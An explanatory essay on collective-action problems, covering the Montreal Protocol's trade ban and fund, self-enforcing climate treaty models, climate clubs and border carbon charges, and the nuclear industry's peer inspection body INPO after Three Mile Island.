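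A trade ban costs almost nothing if every country joins the treaty to avoid it, unlike the fines in Ostrom's experiments, which used up the players' gains. But the ban's effect is hard to measure, because nobody can observe which countries would have stayed out without it. The usual example of a country that joined because of the ban is South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators and joined in 1992. Other treaties have adopted the device, and the 2023 technical note *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* considers it for a treaty on plastic pollution.

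### Paying the poorer countries

Developing countries used few CFCs in the 1980s but expected to need many more refrigerators. The 1987 text gave those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year an extra ten years to meet each deadline, provided they stayed below that level. China and India would have had no limit outside the treaty, but the limit inside it was still generous. They had nearly two billion people between them, so they could have used more than 500,000 tonnes a year, about half of what the whole world used in 1986.

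The 1987 text contained only a promise to "facilitate" financial aid, and China and India stayed out. In London in 1990, members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

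Side payments and the trade ban reinforce each other. In the example, when 60 per cent of its partners have joined, a country loses 12 by staying out and 13 by joining. A payment of slightly more than 1 is then enough to persuade it to join, whereas without the ban the payment would have to be more than 5. The ban also weakens the position of a country that holds out for a larger payment, because the country loses more by waiting as others join.

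The richer countries could stop paying. In the 1990s, Duval asked whether a country that fails to pay its share is breaking the treaty, and what poorer members could do to force payment. The poorer members could respond by delaying their own cuts. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, though $335 million was unspent money carried over.

### Tightening the limits

The first targets were modest. Industrial countries had to freeze consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 per cent from mid-1998. The 50 per cent limit would take effect unless two-thirds of the members, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it, so opponents of the cut had to build a majority and supporters did not.

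Members also had to review the science, technology and costs at least every four years, starting in 1990, and could then tighten the limits. As the evidence of damage grew and substitutes appeared, they agreed in 1990 to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

If the parties could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of total consumption could tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covered, and the decision bound every party. Other countries could therefore outvote the United States or the Soviet Union. In 1946 the Soviet Union had refused to give up its veto over punishments for breaking atomic rules, but it accepted this rule in 1988. Much less was at stake, and a country that disliked a decision could withdraw after giving notice, though it would then face the trade ban. Adding new chemicals was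 harder, since each government had to ratify the change for itself.

The Soviet Union also got a concession. A clause let countries add the output of factories already under construction to their 1986 production, if the factories were in national plans made before 1987. The clause fitted the Soviet five-year plan so closely that few other countries could use it.

### How hard was the problem?

American cost-benefit estimates from the time suggest that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had followed. That would make it the large member of what Olson called a privileged group. Consistent with this, it banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 without waiting for Europe. The estimates depended heavily on skin cancer deaths prevented many decades later, so giving less weight to the distant future would have made the estimated gain smaller.

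If the estimates are roughly right, the treaty is weaker evidence than it seems that countries can solve a hard collective action problem without an enforcer. The biggest user of CFCs did not need to be threatened to cut its use. It also did not face the danger that had stopped disarmament, because a country that secretly kept using CFCs would get cheaper refrigerators but would not gain the power to subjugate the others.

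But American self-interest explains only the American cuts. India and China had less to gain, partly because the skin cancer caused by ozone loss mostly affects people with light skin, and they had more urgent uses for the money. If they had stayed out, growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals elsewhere would eventually have offset much of the American reduction. The trade ban and the fund were aimed at countries in their position, and the treaty does seem to have changed what those governments wanted to do.

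The problem also looked harder beforehand than it proved to be. DeSombre notes that when negotiations began, both the harm and the cost of preventing it were uncertain. The cost was lower than many companies had predicted, partly because of the treaty. No company would spend heavily on a more expensive substitute while customers could still buy CFCs, but a legal limit guaranteed a market for substitutes.

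DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, shows how this changed a producer's interests. It fought regulation for years and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new American rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it began to support international limits. DuPont may have expected to outsell its European rivals in substitutes. It may also have feared that the United States would regulate alone, and wanted its rivals to face the same limits. The growing scientific evidence probably mattered too. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify a drastic cut. About three weeks later, after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over populated areas, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

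It helped that only a couple of dozen companies made nearly all CFCs, and that CFCs were only a small part of DuPont's revenue. A company asked to give up its main product, with no substitute to sell, would have had much less reason to change sides.

### Caught by the atmosphere

Russia was the first great power to miss a deadline. In 1995 it told the other members that it could not stop using CFCs by 1996. Over Russia's objections, they restricted its CFC exports and made aid depend on progress, while foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories. Russian production ended in 2000, four years late. A similar combination of pressure and money had brought countries into the treaty.

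In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported signs of a less open violation involving CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Even developing countries were supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010, but since 2012 the amount in the air had been falling only half as fast as before. The team calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, and concluded that somebody was probably making the chemical again.

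In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby traced about half of the increase, or somewhat more, to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Instruments in South Korea and Japan had recorded bursts of CFC-11, and the team used weather data to work out where the air had come from. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

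The Chinese government disputed the scale of the problem, but it inspected factories and shut down illegal producers. Global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2018, and much of the fall was in eastern China. Publicity was apparently enough without sanctions from other countries, but the culprits seem to have been private companies, which China had the power to stop and little reason to protect. In the Biopreparat case, by contrast, the Soviet government itself was cheating.

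The monitoring needed no one's permission because the air carries the evidence across borders. But about five years passed between the rise in emissions and the first published report. The size of a violation is also hard to see when the gas goes into foam, which releases it over decades. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, a 2019 modelling study, found that the extra emissions had probably done very little damage so far. But if the CFC-11 had gone into foam, production would have been about six times the increase in emissions, and phasing out that production over ten years would have delayed the ozone layer's recovery by about two years.

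### Recovery, and a new class of chemicals

The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026. The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed the 2026 hole's size to unusual weather and estimated that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 level.

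The treaty's exemption for ozone-destroying chemicals used as raw materials for other products may now matter more than cheating. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 per cent of the material would escape. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the paper puts the true figure at about 3.6 per cent and finds that the use of these chemicals as raw materials grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, the leaks could delay ozone recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. Members could remove the exemption, but companies that depend on it have strong reason to resist.

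Many of the substitutes for CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut them by 80 to 85 per cent, with final deadlines between 2036 and 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by October 2026, and that almost all had met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The secretariat projects that the cuts will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

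The Kigali Amendment also bans trade with countries that have not ratified it, starting in 2033 if at least 70 parties have ratified. It passed that threshold long ago, so the 23 Montreal Protocol parties that have not ratified Kigali have about six years before staying out restricts their trade.

The treaty is weaker at checking whether members comply. Instruments detect more HFC-23 than countries' reported emissions can account for. This gas is an especially potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of making another refrigerant. At their meeting in November 2026, members asked for more analysis and encouraged one another to share data voluntarily, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions with few of them, or on measures against illegal trade.

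## Climate agreements among the largest emitters

When governments met in Kyoto in 1997 to negotiate limits on greenhouse gases, some diplomats recommended the Montreal Protocol as a model. The resulting treaty resembled that protocol in several ways but left out the trade ban on non-members. The task was also much harder, because almost every farm, factory, vehicle and power station adds to emissions.

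The shares and changes in the table come from the European Union's emissions database, as reported in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). The last column is emissions divided by population.

| | Share of world emissions, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Tonnes per person, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29.5% | +0.1% | 11 |
| United States | 11.1% | +2.2% | 18 |
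| India | 8.3% | −0.2% | 3 |
| European Union | 5.8% | −0.2% | 7 |

China and the United States together emit about 41 per cent of world emissions. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates that returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100 would require world emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, and by 69 per cent by 2040. If China and the United States held their emissions steady, all other countries would have to cut theirs by about 76 per cent to meet the 2035 target. Even if those countries cut their emissions to zero, the world would not achieve the 69 per cent reduction by 2040.

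China's participation matters more than that of the United States. If only China stayed out, all other countries would need to cut emissions by 98 per cent by 2040, compared with 78 per cent if only the United States stayed out. But China has long held that rich countries should act first, so American absence also makes a Chinese commitment harder to get.

Nobody can force China or the United States to comply with a climate agreement. Both have a veto in the UN Security Council, nuclear weapons, and economies that most other countries depend on for trade. A treaty that includes them therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member stays because it would be worse off if it left.

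### Ten equal countries

Scott Barrett, an economist who co-authored the experiments on uncertain thresholds described earlier, worked out how large a self-enforcing treaty can be. The version of this calculation in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) needs only simple arithmetic.

In a simple model, ten identical countries can each make one cut in emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 2.5 and benefits every country, including that one, by 1. A country that cuts alone loses 1.5, so none does. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 2.5, for a net gain of 7.5.

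Suppose each country can now choose whether to join a treaty, and the members then decide together what is best for them as a group. Two members would each lose 0.5 by cutting emissions, so they do nothing. Three members would each gain 0.5, so they cut. If one of the three left, the other two would stop cutting and the country that left would get nothing instead of 0.5, so all three stay.

A fourth country has no such reason to join. It already gets 3 from the three members' cuts without making any itself. If it joined, it would get 4 and pay 2.5, leaving 1.5. If four countries started with a treaty, any one of them could leave and get 3, because the other three would still gain by continuing.

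The same thing happens in a treaty of all ten. A country that leaves gets 9 instead of 7.5. The other nine could threaten to stop cutting emissions if anyone left, and a country that believed the threat would stay. But once a country had left, the other nine would get 6.5 each if they kept cutting and nothing if they stopped, so they would keep cutting. The country knows this before it leaves, so the threat doesn't deter it.

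Patience can sustain cooperation between two parties, but no amount of it raises the limit here above three countries. Barrett adds the condition that the countries doing the punishing must not all prefer to forgive. He considers a milder punishment, in which the cheat cuts emissions alone for one round and each of the others gets 1. If they forgave the cheat and everyone cut, each would get 0.5 in a treaty of three and 1.5 in a treaty of four. Three countries would therefore punish the cheat, but four would rather forgive it.

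If the cost of a cut rises to 9.5, full cooperation gives each country only 0.5. If one country then leaves, the other nine would lose 0.5 each by continuing to cut, so they stop cutting. The leaver gets nothing, so all ten countries join and stay.

| Cost of a cut | Stable number of members | Each member's gain | Total gain under the treaty | Total gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 75 |
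| 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

The stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the cost of cutting emissions divided by the benefit to each country. The treaty achieves all of the possible gains when they are close to zero, but only 30 per cent of them when they are largest. Wide participation and large gains tend not to go together, because countries can credibly threaten to abandon a treaty only when the treaty brings little gain.

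This is a bleak result, and it depends on several assumptions.

- The countries are identical, and each either makes the full cut or does nothing.
- Each extra cut brings the same benefit. A known threshold for catastrophe would give members the strong reason to stay that some of the laboratory groups had.
- Members cannot pay others to join or punish outsiders through trade.
- Members can renegotiate at any time, and governments care only about their own country's gains.

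Renegotiation can undermine a treaty's ratification threshold. A climate treaty among ten countries could in principle set such a threshold, as the Montreal Protocol did, and require all ten to join. But if nine had ratified and the tenth refused, the nine would gain by amending the clause and going ahead, so the tenth can hold out without stopping the treaty.

Changing some of the other assumptions doesn't increase the predicted cooperation much. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) uses a model in which countries differ in population and each additional emissions cut costs more than the last. A country joins a coalition only if the other members' combined population is no more than twice its own. Under that rule, China and India could form a coalition, but the United States, with about a quarter of China's population, would not join either of them. *Formation of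 international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reports that models with more varied countries can produce large coalitions, but only by including members that contribute little.

The exact numbers are less certain. In Barrett's earlier model (1994), a treaty could have anywhere from two members to every country. *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited* (Rubio and Ulph, 2006) points out that this result came from simulations that didn't stop emissions from falling below zero.

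### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level on average between 2008 and 2012. It set no limits on China, India and other developing countries. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries over the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

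The remaining countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in 2005 after Russia ratified it. Russia's target was its 1990 emissions level, and its emissions had fallen so far since the Soviet collapse that it could expect to sell surplus permits. China's carbon dioxide emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012.

Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, criticised the negotiators for concentrating on targets and timetables before working out who would join and why they would stay. He distinguishes compliance (doing what a treaty requires) from participation (being a member). A country can lawfully escape its obligations by giving notice and leaving, as Canada did in 2011, when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin. A stricter penalty for missing targets would only have given it more reason to leave.

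In November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced parallel goals. The United States would cut emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The economist William Nordhaus suggested that this might be an example of the small coalitions that the theory predicts. The two governments may also have been announcing what each already planned. Neither goal was binding, and China was already trying to reduce its coal smoke. Even so, after the announcement neither government could keep using the other's refusal to act as an excuse.

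Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own pledge, reports on its progress and submits a new pledge every five years. The agreement legally requires countries to submit pledges but not to achieve them, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot impose penalties. Almost every country joined. Barrett had argued in 1999 that free riding can persist in this kind of treaty even when every country takes part, because each one provides too little.

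The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, under Donald Trump, and rejoined three months later under Joe Biden. Trump started a second withdrawal when he returned to office, and it took effect in January 2026. He also ordered his government that month to leave the 1992 framework convention, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the US withdrawal from Paris would cancel about 0.1°C of the progress in its warming projections.

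When the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, no other country followed, and none punished it. The ten-country model would predict both. The remaining members did not want to hurt themselves by ending their own cooperation, which kept the agreement alive but also meant that a country could leave with little penalty.

### What the pledges add up to

UNEP's latest assessment, reprinted in part in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), concludes that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without first exceeding that level by more than 0.1°C. The best remaining path peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, with about an even chance of success. That path requires removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, which may not be possible.

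| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New national pledges, if countries fully carry them out | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

All of these cuts are relative to 2025, so the pledges would deliver at most a third of the reduction that the 1.5°C path requires by 2035. The shortfall is 16 billion tonnes a year for 1.5°C, about as much as China emits now, and 6 billion tonnes for 2°C. According to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), the pledges put the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century. Policies already in place would lead to 2.8°C.

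Emissions grew by 0.8 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015. According to UNEP's summary, 63 countries reduced their emissions over that decade, by 1.8 billion tonnes in total, while another 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

### A club with a tariff

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a club of countries that would make it expensive for others to stay out. Members would charge their own polluters at least an agreed price for each tonne of carbon dioxide, through a tax or a permit market. They would also put a tariff of a few per cent on all imports from non-members, however cleanly the goods were made.

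Without the club, a country that considers only its own interest will set its carbon price to match the damage it suffers itself. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of harm worldwide and the country bears a tenth of that, it will charge its polluters $2.50 a tonne. Nordhaus estimated that carbon prices chosen this way would average about 12 per cent of the efficient level.

He tested the club in a model with 15 regions, four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 per cent. In one example, the United States decides whether to join when all other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

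| | Stay out | Join | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, joining costs the United States $11.9 billion in emission cuts and saves it $10.7 billion in climate damage. If it stays out, it spends almost nothing and still saves $7.3 billion, mainly because other countries cut their emissions. With a tariff, the United States loses $15.6 billion in trade if it stays out, but gains $36.7 billion from taxing the countries still outside if it joins. In this example, those countries are mostly poorer, which makes the club look less fair, and the gain would disappear if they joined too.

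No region joined at any carbon price when the tariff was zero. With a tariff above zero, the results depended heavily on the carbon price required of members.

| Carbon price per tonne | Emission cut if every region joins | Tariff that makes the club work |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 2–3% |
| $25 | 18% | 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | about 5% |
| $100 | 72% | even 10% is not enough for everyone to join |

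A higher carbon price makes membership more costly, but the penalty for staying out remains the same. At moderate tariffs, a club that required a $100 carbon price produced a lower average price than one that required $50, because so many regions stayed out. The tariff reduces the trade-off between wide participation and large gains but does not remove it. The 45 per cent cut needed by 2035 falls between the last two rows, though the comparison is rough because the model uses 2011 technology and emissions.

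Nordhaus left out side payments, which had helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol, because he feared they would lead to endless renegotiation. For example, if three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and the third can then make one of them a better offer. His fear seems too pessimistic, since the protocol's ozone fund has survived for more than three decades, although it distributes far less money than a climate fund would have to.

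A more serious weakness is the assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation, but a great power could ignore the prohibition. In April 2025, when the United States sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China raised its own to 125 per cent and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need. Both countries reduced their tariffs within weeks. A climate tariff of 3 per cent would be a much smaller provocation, but a government that expected the tariff to rise might retaliate before it did.

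Iverson (2024) designed a climate club that requires less of reluctant countries. In the model, the United States and the European Union form a first tier that sets its own carbon price, and other countries must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. Each first-tier member has a reason to raise its price because doing so also raises everyone else's. Total emission cuts reach about a third of the efficient level, which is four and a half times what countries would cut separately. The United States has left even the Paris Agreement, so the club is not a realistic plan for the near future.

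### Europe's border charge

The European Union has introduced a narrower measure, a carbon border charge on iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. European producers of these goods need permits for their emissions, and from January 2026 importers owe a matching charge on the emissions from making the goods abroad. Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid where the goods were made.

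The charge starts small because European producers still get most of their permits free. Suppose the standard for a tonne of steel is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a permit costs €80. In 2026, an importer pays only for emissions above 97.5 per cent of the standard. The importer would pay €3 for a tonne of steel that just meets the standard and €43 for a tonne that caused 2 tonnes of emissions. By 2034, when the free permits are due to end, those charges would be €120 and €160.

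Importers cannot buy the certificates for their 2026 purchases until February 2027, so the charge has not yet raised any money. Any effect so far comes from companies and governments preparing for it.

Nordhaus and Barrett both gave reasons to expect little from border duties based on carbon content. Nordhaus argued that such duties do little to persuade countries to join an agreement, because most emissions don't come from making traded goods. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, for example, so a border charge hardly affects its coal-fired power stations. An exporter can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which lowers its bill without lowering its emissions. Barrett thought it virtually impossible to calculate the emissions from producing every traded good. The European Union largely avoided that problem by covering only a few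 basic materials and setting default values for importers without good data, but this left out most international trade.

Europe's carbon charge on imports gives governments that dislike it a reason to price carbon themselves. If India makes its steelworks pay for their emissions, the money stays in India, whereas otherwise some of it goes to Europe.

**China** has called the charge discriminatory and objected to the default values for its products. In 2025 it extended its national carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium. China had planned this expansion for years, and its carbon price has been a small fraction of the European one, so the expansion may not be a response to Europe.

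India has been one of the strongest critics, arguing that the charge makes poorer countries pay for a problem that richer ones mostly caused. It threatened to retaliate while building its own carbon market. When India and the European Union concluded talks on a trade agreement in January 2026, India didn't get an exemption, but it was assured of any flexibility given to other countries.

The United States has no national carbon price that importers could deduct from the European Union's carbon border charge, and it has asked for easier treatment. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the European Commission noted American concerns about smaller companies and promised to work on additional flexibility. If the United States won a broad exemption, India could claim one too. The charge is most likely to fail through concessions to the trading partner that Europe has the most to lose by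 offending.

### Is free riding really the obstacle?

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that the focus on free riding is misplaced. In their view, the main conflict is inside countries, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, such as coal miners and oil field owners. *Comment*, a reply by Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), summarises the article's case against the usual theory. If free riding were the problem, governments would match one another's policies and would do nothing without a formal agreement to limit free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger say the record supports neither prediction.

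But the theory doesn't necessarily make those predictions. In Nordhaus's model, a country without an agreement charges its polluters for the share of the damage that the country itself bears. It takes some action because that share is above zero, but it doesn't match other countries' efforts because the share doesn't depend on what they do. A world of free riders could therefore include plenty of unreciprocated action, though that action would be too weak.

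The size of each country's effort is therefore a better test. The European Union produces about 17 per cent of world output. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, the top of the range that Nordhaus used, a Europe that counted only its own losses would charge about $17 a tonne. Its permits have mostly traded between €60 and €90 since 2022. They cover less than half of its emissions, and many have been given away free, but Europe is still doing more than it would if it were free riding.

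American policy fits the theory badly for a different reason. In 2022 Congress passed the largest package of clean energy subsidies in the country's history, and in 2025 it repealed much of it. The incentive to free ride had hardly changed in those three years, but control of Congress and the presidency had. The Senate vote of 1997 is better evidence for the theory, because senators objected that China and India would face no emissions limits. Some of them may have used that objection as an excuse to protect coal and oil producers in their own states, but it would have been less effective if voters hadn't cared whether other countries did their share.

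China's production of solar panels and batteries is the most important evidence that a large emitter can help reduce emissions without a treaty requiring it. China makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and about three quarters of its batteries. In 2024 it installed more solar capacity than the United States had installed in its entire history. Its main aims were to build export industries, reduce its dependence on imported oil and clean up its air, but its production has also made clean energy cheaper for everyone.

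In the ten-country model, cheaper technology lowers the cost of an emissions cut. If the cost falls only from 9.5 to 2.5, the stable treaty shrinks from ten members to three. But once the cost falls below 1, each country gains by cutting alone, and all ten do so without a treaty. Real countries have thousands of possible cuts with different costs, so cheaper technology brings the cuts below that threshold one by one.

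Argus Media reports that emissions from the power sector, where solar panels and batteries help most, fell by about 0.3 per cent in 2025, while those from every other sector rose. According to UNEP's summary, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected.

The reaction to China's exports also supports Aklin and Mildenberger. A country that wanted only to free ride should welcome cheap panels and cars subsidised by another government. In 2024 the United States instead imposed tariffs of 50 per cent on Chinese solar cells and 100 per cent on Chinese electric cars, largely to protect its own manufacturers. It was also worried about depending on a rival for energy equipment, which is a problem between states.

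Domestic politics seems to explain which countries act, and when, better than free riding does. But free riding remains a good explanation for why so few governments pay for cuts that bring little local benefit. A solar farm can pay for itself, but capturing the carbon dioxide from a cement works makes cement more expensive and does almost nothing for the people nearby. Removing carbon dioxide from the air also costs money and brings little local benefit, and the path back to 1.5°C requires removing 320 billion tonnes of it. No country has much reason to pay for its share unless others pay too.

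## American nuclear power companies policing one another after Three Mile Island

The climate treaties leave each country free to neglect its share of the work. In 1979 the companies that ran American nuclear power stations voluntarily gave up some of that freedom by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades every plant and shows the grades to all the companies' chief executives at once. INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can do both. Because the companies always had an enforcer above them, it is hard to tell how much their policing of one another achieved.

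### Why one accident threatened every plant

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The backlash also hurt other nuclear companies, because the public could not easily tell a careful operator from a careless one. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, add that a frightened country can close all its reactors because electricity has other sources. Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

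The industry's reputation was a public good that each company could free ride on. A company that skimped on safety kept the savings, but an accident at its plant would hurt every company. Walter McCarthy, head of the utility Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The main history of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this idea.

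The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 that obeying government rules did not guarantee safety and that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". The commission described the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as "recently created", so the companies had acted before the commission published its advice. By the end of 1980, every American utility that operated or was building a nuclear plant had joined INPO.

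The Kemeny Commission also wanted power companies to learn from one another's mistakes. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. Nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island, who made much the same error 18 months later.

### Inspection by colleagues

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. It found that a team of about 20 spent two weeks inspecting each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one visit. INPO matched industry salaries, which government agencies usually can't do, so its staff knew as much as the people they inspected.

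INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them every grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. One executive described the meeting to Rees as "management by embarrassment". In the laboratory games described earlier, players had to pay to punish a free rider and risked retaliation. At INPO's meeting, the other executives give up almost nothing to embarrass a peer, and INPO's president delivers the bad news rather than a rival.

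At first INPO sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and concluded that the inspectors were holding back criticism because chief executives worried about the risks of putting it in writing. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive later said that this had made discussions more candid. INPO also shares lessons from incidents on a private website, without naming the plant.

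This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge INPO's work, and a shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the trial began to expose damaging facts about both. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that other nuclear companies pressed them to settle, and they did.

Insurance makes it costly to ignore INPO. Plant owners insure against damage and lost power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. NEIL sees INPO's grades and charges well-run plants less. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably lose its cover. As of 2011, none had tried. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, the insurance rule lets a party leave but makes leaving expensive.

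### Asleep at Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO's influence came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, which owned it jointly with other utilities. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to the company's board, and the company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO's inspectors reported declining standards at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent another team, and in November 1986 the grade improved to 4. The oil spill commission's report says that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept its licence and went on operating.

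The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order. According to Pate's letter, however, the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional, and the engineers told managers what they had seen and went to the NRC when nothing changed. People interviewed later described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, as well as video games and rubber-band fights.

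After the shutdown, INPO had much more influence. At the company's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The panel and INPO both concluded that the trouble began at head office, while the company blamed the plant. In September 1987 the NRC's commissioners also rejected the company's explanation, and INPO's inspectors gave Peach Bottom another 5.

In a letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that nobody at head office had been held accountable for it. He asked the Philadelphia Electric Company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC. In March, Philadelphia Electric (1988) announced a new president and said that its chairman and chief executive, James Everett, would retire. Everett stayed on the board as chairman of its executive committee.

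INPO's private warnings about Peach Bottom failed to fix the plant for more than two years, though people in the industry remember the case as proof of INPO's power. The company's head office changed only after the NRC closed the plant. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. INPO contributed by showing the board that its own executives were at fault, a judgment that was harder to dismiss when it came from other nuclear companies. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989.

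### Did the plants become safer?

Meltdowns are too rare to show whether safety has improved from year to year, so researchers often count unplanned shutdowns instead. Many of these are scrams, in which the reactor stops within seconds. A scram usually means something has failed, and the sudden stop strains the equipment, which may cause another failure.

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied 5,349 periods of operation at 47 reactors. It estimated the risk that a running reactor would have an unplanned shutdown, adjusting for the time since its last refuelling and the length of its previous stop. Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980–85 and 49 per cent lower in 1986–91. The reactors with the worst records improved most, as one would expect if INPO and the NRC concentrated on the weakest plants. However, an unusually bad record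 also tends to improve by chance. The two Peach Bottom reactors improved by only about 25 and 14 per cent.

The output of American reactors also rose, from less than half of the maximum possible in the early 1970s to about 91 per cent in 2010. The NRC reports that workers' exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level by 2007.

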